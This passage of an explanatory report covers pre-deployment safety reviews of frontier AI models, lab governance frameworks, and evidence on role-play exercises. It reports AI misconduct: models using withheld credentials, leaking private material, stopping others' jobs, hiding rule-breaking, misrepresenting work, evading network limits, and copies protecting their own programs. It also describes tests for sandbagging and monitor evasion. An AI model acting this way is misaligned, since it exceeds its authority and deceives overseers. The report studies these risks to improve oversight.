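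For 24 hours, Anthropic therefore kept the first usable version out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model carries out programming tasks with many steps by itself. Only a small group could test it. The team brought together specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), interpretability (what happens inside the network) and security. They ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, of which Anthropic names eight:

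| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| An AI investigator puts the model through many simulated scenarios | Misbehaviour across a wide range of situations |
| A similar investigation, with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed | Whether it behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| Tests of its skill at evading safeguards | Whether it could do harm unnoticed |
| Checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly | Whether it is hiding dangerous abilities |
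| Problems it must solve without writing out its reasoning | How much it can work out where monitors cannot read it |
| A week of real coding requests from staff, run again on the new model | How it handles the company's ordinary work |
| A review of its recent behaviour in training | Short cuts and rule-breaking it has already shown |
| Attacks by security specialists | Whether it would steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys |

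Several of these assessments make up for weaknesses in others. For example, good behaviour in a simulated scenario is less reassuring if the model has recognised the simulation, so researchers can suppress that awareness inside the network and see whether the behaviour gets worse. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic later found signs that the final version of Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was in a test.

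The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even when the security specialists pressured it. In one test, its system prompt (the text that sets a model up for a task) contained malicious instructions, and the model told the user about them instead of obeying.

Other results were less comforting. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also solve harder problems without writing anything down, which makes hidden planning more plausible. It sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic thought the model's competence made these faults harder to spot but still possible to detect, which is reassuring only if someone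 keeps checking the model's work after release.

Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and then lifted the block. In its account of the review, Anthropic does not say which result would have led them to keep the block, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

### What the team missed

By early April, Anthropic had recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In several cases, an early version of the model looked for login details that staff had deliberately withheld, and used some that it found. It put internal technical material that an employee had wanted kept private on a public website. When another employee asked it to stop one test job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In rare cases, it tried to hide that it had broken a rule.

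The 24-hour review did not catch the most concerning of these behaviours. Anthropic learned about them only by monitoring the model while staff used it, and it admits that when it first deployed the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed.

The team's main conclusion held up. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had no hidden aim of its own and had been trying to finish the tasks people gave it, though by means they would not have accepted. The company had set up the review mainly to find out whether the model would turn against it. But a model that is trying to help can still take a reckless shortcut that loses an employee a day's work.

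There had been some warning during training, when the model occasionally got round restrictions on its network access to download material that made a task easier. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found attempts in about 0.05% of episodes and successes in about 0.01%. Anthropic was concerned but could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work. The review team was also looking at training records, so part of the difficulty was deciding what the evidence meant.

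The later incidents suggest a better test. Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get around a restriction when it lacked access it needed for a task, or when a fault or outage blocked it. Testers can create both situations on purpose. For example, they could give the model a reasonable job, withhold one permission it needs, and watch whether it stops to ask. Replaying a week of old requests might not produce the same obstacles.

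### Would more time have helped?

Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. In a later retrospective, the company identified several weaknesses besides the lack of a rehearsal. A longer session would fix only some of them.

The deadline encouraged the team to focus on the most obvious failures. Another day or two would probably help, because they could go back to results that were odd but not alarming.

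The team also tested too few long tasks, which were the ones that worried Anthropic most. The AI investigator has trouble simulating a very long working session convincingly, and a second day of testing would not have fixed that. Anthropic is addressing this by running more tests inside the tools its staff use. By the time it published the system card, its automated investigations could give the model real tools on isolated computers, with copies of the company's own code and earlier sessions from real users.

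Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, so a short session could easily contain no example. Adding computers may help more than adding hours, if the tasks are realistic enough to provoke the behaviour.

Access is the hardest problem. Anthropic kept the test group small to limit the damage the model could do, but a small group will not think of everything that hundreds of employees do in an ordinary week. If the company gives every employee access, it gets that variety but takes the risk that the review was supposed to prevent. A company could widen access in steps, perhaps by adding one department at a time and keeping the model away from important systems. That would take days or weeks, and would be closer to a cautious release than to a red-team session.

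Anthropic's full assessment of Mythos Preview was much larger than the 24-hour review. It took many hundreds of hours of experts' time and produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Anthropic still considered it difficult to evaluate long sessions of this kind outside real use.

### Why Anthropic wants to repeat it

Anthropic nevertheless judged the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests. It does not explain its reasoning in detail, but there is a good case for the review. It delayed wide internal use by a day, and if the model had readily agreed to steal its own weights, the security specialists would have had a good chance of finding out before it reached the company's systems. The team also noticed early signs of problems that later became clearer, including the model's habit of misrepresenting its work.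 In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, identifies the new review as an important detail that others had overlooked.

The main argument against such a check is that people may relax after a model passes. Anthropic came to use Mythos Preview widely, often with more freedom and less human attention than it had given earlier models. It attributes this to the model's reliability in testing and early use, and does not suggest that the 24-hour review alone was responsible. Still, a company that lifts a block after a successful review should say which controls remain. Monitoring Mythos Preview after the review turned out to be more informative than the review itself.

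### Later models

Anthropic's published record does not show whether the company kept its promise to repeat the review. The system card for Mythos Preview has a separate section on the review, but neither the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one. Anthropic may have repeated the review without describing it.

Both cards describe what happened when staff used the models. Anthropic used early versions of Mythos 5 extensively in-house before release. Its monitoring found that the model got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. It also found that several copies of Mythos 5, accidentally sharing a workspace, shut down one another's programs and tried to protect their own, a problem that a test of one model working alone would miss.

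Some of the gaps in the February review remained in September. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that its automated investigations had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of models working together, and that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught the recent incidents. In response, Anthropic added measures of attempts to escape a test environment and looked more closely for other blind spots.

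In April, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The incidents made it less certain, so by September it had raised the rating to low. It also asked METR to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. An investigation of that length can follow up leads that a 24-hour team would have to drop.

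Checks before internal deployment matter even more for a model that will never be released to the public, because there is no later release decision at which testers could catch what an early review missed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company intends to use only internally.

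## How do the results reach the people who decide?

On Saturday evening, the testers in the invented weekend case have a serious finding. In one of 300 tasks, the coding model used a password that nobody had given it to log in to another system. The chief executive will decide about Monday's launch, but she was not at the session. What she reads on Sunday depends on the people in between, who all have good reasons to keep the message short:

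| Document | How it describes the finding |
|---|---|
| Tester's notes | Found the password file, logged in to the billing server, left this out of its summary to the user |
| Session report | Used an unauthorised password in 1 of 300 tasks |
| Advisory group's memo | Rare problem with passwords, which existing access controls should contain |
| Chief executive's briefing | No reason to delay; extra monitoring recommended |

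Nobody in this chain has lied, but whoever wrote the session report left out that the model had not disclosed the login, and the advisory group assumed that untested access controls would work. The chief executive could catch both problems by asking for the tester's original notes and phone number.

### OpenAI's route from test to decision

OpenAI requires staff to first compile the results of automated tests, with any observations that affect how to read them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report must then explain the ways severe harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. It should also list notable limitations of the evidence, where a test that failed to run would naturally be recorded.

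Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have a dangerous ability. This score doesn't settle the question, because the advisory group judges all the evidence together. If every score is low, the group may recommend no further action, so it has to weigh any odd red-team result against those low scores. The group's judgement can also favour caution. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

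The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The chair makes the group's final decisions, and the framework doesn't require the group to report minority views. The group tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is sensible when a small fix is enough, but it may encourage people to propose more monitoring when the evidence supports a delay.

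The group can slow a decision by asking for further tests or outside opinions, unless the chief executive acts without it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, which is useful for a hosted model but too late once outsiders have copied the weights. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so a tester may be able to find out whether a warning reached the people who decide.

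Events outside the company can change how it responds to a finding. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The same result for the same model might therefore require an extra safeguard in March but not in June.

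Testers should also know which definition of severe harm applies before they label a finding "below threshold". The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows legal definitions, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

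### Anthropic's route

Anthropic assesses its overall risk on a schedule separate from individual releases. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision.

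The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. This exception is useful because a company that is losing ground to a rival will find that argument tempting.

Anthropic can release a model before its next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn what the testers found.

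Outside reviewers also get the report late. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It wants to move this review ahead of the board's, but for now reviewers are more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. METR published its review of the August 2026 report in October. It questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

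The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate much of AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust can also request one.

Anthropic also has an internal Stress-Testing Team. For its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let this team and other technical staff read the passages removed from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. The current policy still requires internal criticism but doesn't name the team. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete text, but the policy now guarantees it only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. The change protects secrets but leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

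A summary of the same update could easily leave out its warning. Anthropic rated the risk very low but admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors made this model dangerous, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. An executive who remembers only the "very low" rating will miss that warning, which matters most for the next release.

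Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review process before internal deployment, which suggests that the company has kept some form of the 24-hour review it gave Mythos Preview. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required staff to prepare a response plan when test results reached an alert threshold, meaning that a model might be close to a dangerous level of ability. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan, according to the passage quoted in *All the labs AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison on the discussion site LessWrong. The framework named three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so a tester with an urgent finding could not tell which council had to approve the plan, or whether one council's approval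 was enough.

### What happened to drills and fast tracks

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. It also had a fast track for urgent risks, and it already let leadership decide without the advisory group. The later documents differ mainly on drills:

| Document | Safety drills | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first framework, December 2023 | Recommended at least yearly | Yes |
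| OpenAI's second version, April 2025 | Lower priority, with no schedule | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but it refers readers to the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework* |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The April 2025 version mentions safety drills only in its list of changes. A company can still run drills that its framework doesn't require, but outsiders then have no commitment they can hold it to.

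The fast track is for responding to dangers, not for approving launches. If staff learn that a released model can help someone build a weapon, they can ask the advisory group to handle the report urgently while the group's chair arranges any immediate action with the company's leadership. The framework sets no time limit in hours or days, so without a drill nobody knows how long this process takes.

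OpenAI also has a response plan for AI safety incidents, which covers how staff assess an incident and its severity, and whom they notify. Staff might learn of an incident from automatic monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. After an investigation, they may hold a retrospective to record lessons. These steps would make a good script for a tabletop exercise, since they already specify who should do what.

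An exercise's results could help OpenAI meet another of its requirements. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. People who have just played through a bad month after launch should be good at listing such conditions. In the earlier three-hour game, for example, one would be that engineers can no longer cut off a single partner.

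### Planning for a crisis

AI companies were running scenario exercises in 2026, but there is little public evidence about release decisions. In October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow an AI catastrophe. They considered a cyberattack most likely, perhaps one that cut off banking, internet access, power or water.

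The executives' main concern was the political reaction. They expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, although a divided party and an economy that depends on AI investment would make that difficult. The companies were focusing on educating members of Congress because they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Curi describes the planning as red-teaming for worst-case scenarios, using the term in a sense closer to its military meaning than to the practice of attacking a model.

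OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" to discuss a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is the best public evidence that the company continued some kind of drill after 2025, but it does not cover who takes part, how often the exercises happen, or whether anyone practises withdrawing a model.

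A crisis exercise of this kind starts after the harm has happened, and its results go mainly to the people who handle communications, government relations and emergency response. The results of an exercise about a release have to reach the chief executive while the company can still change who gets the model. One scenario can serve both purposes if the facilitator runs it twice. The group could first deal with a power cut caused by a released model, then go back to the week before launch and ask what they would have needed to know to hold the model back.

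### Government testing before release

In the United States, companies decide whether to give the federal government early access to new models. A White House review framework can give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). That is much longer than a one-day session, and government specialists may know about threats that a company's testers do not. But the review can be shorter, and if the company retrains the model in the third week, the government's early results will apply to an older version.

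Under a voluntary arrangement, officials can tell the company about a bad result, but the result alone does not let them stop the release. In the summer of 2026, the government used a different power, export controls, to halt two of Anthropic's newest models after phone calls between officials and the company's executives, according to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's coverage.

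Anthropic has proposed a formal power to block models. In a draft bill that it circulated in Congress, independent evaluators would examine AI companies and their most advanced models from time to time. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) describes what would follow:

1. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
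2. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop distribution of the model.
3. The judge would decide. No other federal agency could act on its own.

The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The evaluated company could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

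Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, argued that blocking a model is such a drastic step that courts should guard against abuse of the power. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the judge would have to weigh harm to the developer but not harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model in use. He also criticised the bill for taking away the states' power to suspend models. Cimino replied that Anthropic would give the states a larger role and that it was probably time to revisit the 50-death threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this an improvement but still considered the bill far short of the strong federal standard Anthropic had said it wanted.

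In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under his proposal, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

Even if Congress adopted the draft bill, most findings from a short exercise would never reach a judge. One unauthorised login in 300 tasks is a good reason to withhold a model from a hospital supplier, but it is very hard to present as an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Companies would still have to decide such cases by their own rules.

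### Advice, or a rule agreed in advance

Most exercises produce advice, which the decision-maker can weigh against other considerations. The alternative is to agree beforehand that a particular result will trigger a particular action.

OpenAI uses such a rule for AI agents inside the company. When its monitoring system warns that an agent may be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under an advisory system, staff who were still unsure after 30 minutes could easily let the agent keep running while they watched for another hour.

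The main argument for a rule is that people can write it before they are under pressure to launch. Suppose the weekend team and the chief executive agree on Friday that the hospital supplier will get no access if the model uses a password nobody gave it. On Sunday, with 40 partners waiting, one such login in 300 tasks may start to look acceptable. Under the rule, anyone who still wants to go ahead has to argue openly for an exception. The rule also protects a junior tester, who only has to report what happened rather than persuade the chief executive to cancel a launch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and an advisory exercise relies on their being willing.

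OpenAI's written rule is much stronger. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked area such as cyber-security, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The argument for treating results as advice is that a test fixed in advance can turn out to be the wrong one. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

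Fixed deadlines also caused trouble. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The extra days had allowed better testing, so the company extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. It has also struggled to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It revised that definition in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold is hard to apply.

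The biggest dispute is over a promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

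Anthropic's argument applies much more strongly to an indefinite halt than to a short delay. A company may fall permanently behind if it stops developing new models, but not if it spends two more days investigating a suspicious login. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without an incident prompting it. A rule that delays work by a few days is therefore realistic even in a competitive industry.

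Companies can rewrite their own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. However, its board must approve each change, and the company must publish it by the day it takes effect. This provides some protection against a manager quietly changing the policy right after an unwelcome exercise result. An informal rule for a single exercise needs similar protection, such as sending a copy to the board before the session starts.

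Whether a result should be binding also depends on the exercise. A matrix game makes a poor automatic trigger because dice settle some of its events. A tabletop exercise can support a binding rule if observers measure actual performance, such as whether staff can cut off a partner within 30 minutes. A red-team session suits a binding rule best when the behaviour being tested is easy to recognise and serious enough that one case matters.

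The action that follows can be modest. In the weekend case, the company could agree that after an unauthorised login, it will leave the hospital supplier out of the launch, and the chief executive must read the tester's original notes before any other partner gets access. She could still launch on Monday, but she would have to send the board her written reasons the same day.

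## What do role-play exercises tell decision-makers, and how accurate are they?

People recommend role-play exercises mainly to predict what others will do, expose gaps in a plan, and train the people who will have to decide. A chief executive about to launch a model should know which of these she is relying on, because an exercise can do one well and another badly. For example, an exercise that wrongly predicts a rival's next move may still reveal that nobody knows how to cut off a single partner's access.

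Prediction is the easiest of these benefits to test, because researchers can compare what the players did with what happened in the real conflict. The main experiments used conflicts in business, politics and employment, and none of them involved AI.

### Acting out a conflict to predict its outcome

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested role-play on real conflicts that had already ended. In the method described in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), each player received one role, adopted it, and only then read about the conflict. In a pay dispute between nurses and their hospital, for example, a group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players put on name badges and negotiated, usually for 30 to 90 minutes. Then they chose from a short list the outcome that matched their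 group's decision.

Green treated the decision the players reached as the forecast, so they did not have to predict anything. If a group ran out of time, its members recorded what they thought they would have decided. A forecast was correct if it matched what the real parties had done.

For comparison, other students read the same material and picked the outcome they thought most likely. So did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, later added three conflicts to five of the original six. These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

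| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students in roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand more public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about a new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
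| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Students who acted out the conflicts were right twice as often as the game theorists, who did no better than students using their own judgement. Before some of his talks, Green asked 77 people, including academics, business school alumni and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. Their median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

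Repeating the role-play made it more reliable. The most common result among the groups was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, whereas the game theorists' most common answer was correct for only three. A company that runs only one role-play can't know beforehand how likely its result is to be correct, because that chance ranged from 29% to 90% across the conflicts in the table.

### Why imagining the other side is not enough

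Managers often try to predict a rival's behaviour by putting themselves in its position. *Role Thinking* tested this method on nine conflicts by asking people to think about how each party would see the situation. Naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and second-year university students were right 33% of the time. Guessing would have given 28%. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

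In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green likewise found that experts using their own judgement were little better than novices at forecasting decisions, and that neither group did much better than guessing. Adding more clever people to a meeting is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

This is probably because the outcome of a conflict depends on a chain of offers, refusals and misunderstandings that is hard to work out in one's head. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1961 that no straightforward analysis can map every course such a conflict could take, but that role-play generates this complexity by itself.

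A group's actions are also better evidence than each player's beliefs. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people estimated a fair settlement of a legal dispute. Half had learned beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and the other half the defendant. Each side interpreted the same papers in its own favor, and their estimates diverged. A launch manager playing their own role will probably have the same bias, but in a negotiation the other players can resist it.

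### How far to trust these experiments

The main weakness of Green's evidence is that his hundreds of forecasts cover only eight conflicts, which he chose partly because information about them was easy to get. Role-play forecast more accurately than the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The result still may not hold for other types of conflict.

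Hindsight is another problem, because the researchers wrote the list of possible outcomes for six of the eight conflicts after the conflict was over. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may also stress the facts that turned out to matter when describing it. Every method used the same material, so hindsight affects the comparison between methods less than it affects the 62%. A company writing a brief about next week's launch does not know which facts will matter, so it should expect lower accuracy.

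Green's original study also had a sixth conflict, which the table leaves out. The directors of a drug company had to decide what to do about Panalba, one of its products, with no consumers or regulators in the room. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) excluded the case because the opposing parties never met, and Green excluded it from his later study too. That is reasonable, and even with Panalba included, role-players were right more often overall than game theorists, by 64% to 37%. But Panalba is the case most like a release decision, in which a company's leaders decide among themselves about a product that affects people outside. Role-players predicted it much better than students using their own judgement, who were right 34% of the time, though asking what would best serve the directors'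 interests may predict a boardroom decision just as well as acting it out.

Armstrong had a stake in the work he was judging, since he and his colleagues had supplied the role-play results for four of the six original conflicts. He also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. Armstrong argued that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and their names would appear in print, while many of the students took part only because they were in class that day.

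Erev, Goodwin and their colleagues suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict, so Green added the three new cases to check. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on them, but role-play reached 63%. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of a commentary by Wright, reports Bolton's objection that people need some game theory to design a role-play. Green also admits that the experts apparently built no formal models, so he tested how game theorists forecast when asked, rather than game theory itself.

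In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the critics, Green (2002) invited supporters of game theory to repeat the research. The most convincing test would come from people with no stake in either method and would use conflicts that are still unresolved when the players meet.

### Using role-play to predict reactions to a release

Green's role-plays were simpler than most exercises about AI. The players' own bargaining determined the outcome, with no dice and no facilitator to decide whether an action worked. In a matrix game, the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator's judgement and on luck, so the 62% accuracy figure does not apply. The figure also does not apply to predictions of how the AI model will behave, because the players understand the model no better than the scenario's author does.

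Green's method suits a release decision best when the company needs to predict which of a few options one other party will choose. In the invented case, the company is considering giving access to ten partners but not to the hospital software supplier. The supplier could wait, demand a lower price or sign with the rival. The company could split 40 employees into ten groups of four, with two people on each side, and have all the groups negotiate at the same time for an hour.

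Suppose the supplier signs with the rival in six of the ten groups. The company should take that result seriously, but ten groups is a small sample. If the company ran the same role-play hundreds of times, the supplier might plausibly sign with the rival in anywhere from 26% to 88% of the runs. That range accounts only for differences between groups. A mistake in the brief, such as the wrong end date for the supplier's contract, would mislead all ten groups in the same way.

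Less common role-play results can also be useful. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher, John Wiley. The estimated chance of the contract being cancelled was 12% from people using their own judgement and 42% from role-play. Both methods predicted that an agreement was more likely, but the parties cancelled the contract. Someone who had seen the 42% estimate would have had good reason to prepare for cancellation.

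Green estimates that an experienced person needs about a week to write a concise and accurate description of a conflict, while acting it out takes an hour or so.

Even an accurate forecast may not change the decision. In 1999, executives at the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy played the managers of competing generators in a new market. The results were so different from what the executives believed that they ignored them. The company suffered for it, and a manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future". In a more serious case, described in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, and it failed.

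These stories are easy to remember because the players were right. Leaders have surely also ignored role-plays that were wrong, but nobody has a reason to retell those stories.

### What happened in 43 games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, usually has eight to 12 players in four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then works out all the results together, sometimes with dice. Teams can keep actions secret. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

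Players compete over "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Three facilitators ran 43 games, totaling nearly 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked each facilitator to write down what kept happening and grouped the answers into 12 patterns.

Several patterns concern conflict between countries. Players formed national blocs, built up talent and computing power, and argued over autonomous weapons. American elections interrupted long-term plans. Disputes over Taiwan and its chip factories slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Trailing teams often attacked the leader near the end. Hacking was common throughout, and players often discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen the model weights or research secrets they had spent hours developing.

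Other patterns are more relevant to a company's release decision. The company teams spent time persuading governments that safety mattered, but the teams racing for the most advanced AI left their own safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

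No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered that choice to the team about to deploy. Many of the players also came from backgrounds in which people take these risks seriously.

The game's result is better evidence that competition can override good intentions than that it always will, because players have less reason to delay than real companies do. Teams often reach the most advanced AI in the last turn, when waiting probably means losing, and players don't have to answer to customers, courts or colleagues afterwards. Real companies have delayed models over safety, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, though the stakes were much lower than in the game's final turn.

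The designers also built some of the patterns into the rules. They made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments often ended up reacting. They also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so that players would feel that progress might surprise them. The game's timetable turned out to be closer to reality than the designers' own estimates, but that isn't evidence that the players' decisions were realistic.

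Those playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually sat together and planned as one team, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. Most players were European or American, and the facilitators found them less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The Chinese teams' joint planning may therefore reflect Western players' ideas about China more than how its government and companies would behave.

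Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge such limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they admit to steering stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally. They exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. Players came mostly through word of mouth, and only four of the 43 sessions were for AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build and run their own games so that people can compare the results.

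### Three European governments face the same crisis

RAND's European exercises had fewer sessions, but the players were much closer to real power. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Between 15 and 20 officials played cabinet members.

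In the first of two turns, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and public weights. The government could still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer helped much.

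Shamir and colleagues count six issues that dominated all three discussions, although their list has seven entries:

- when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis
- how to deal with a company the state has supported
- how to manage risks that nobody can measure reliably
- how to prevent misuse of a model with public weights
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to build better institutions
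- which allies, and perhaps adversaries, to share intelligence with

Because the officials had not agreed on what would count as a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also lacked an up-to-date picture of which infrastructure was most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. Their priorities afterwards included thresholds agreed in advance, regular reviews of cyber defences, and government experts who could test a model without relying on its developer.

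Because this happened in three countries, it is less likely that one unusual group was responsible. But all three used the same scenario, and the officials relied on the developer's own risk assessment partly because that scenario gave them no independent one. Whether a real government would have an independent assessment depends on its staff and its agreements with AI companies, which officials can check.

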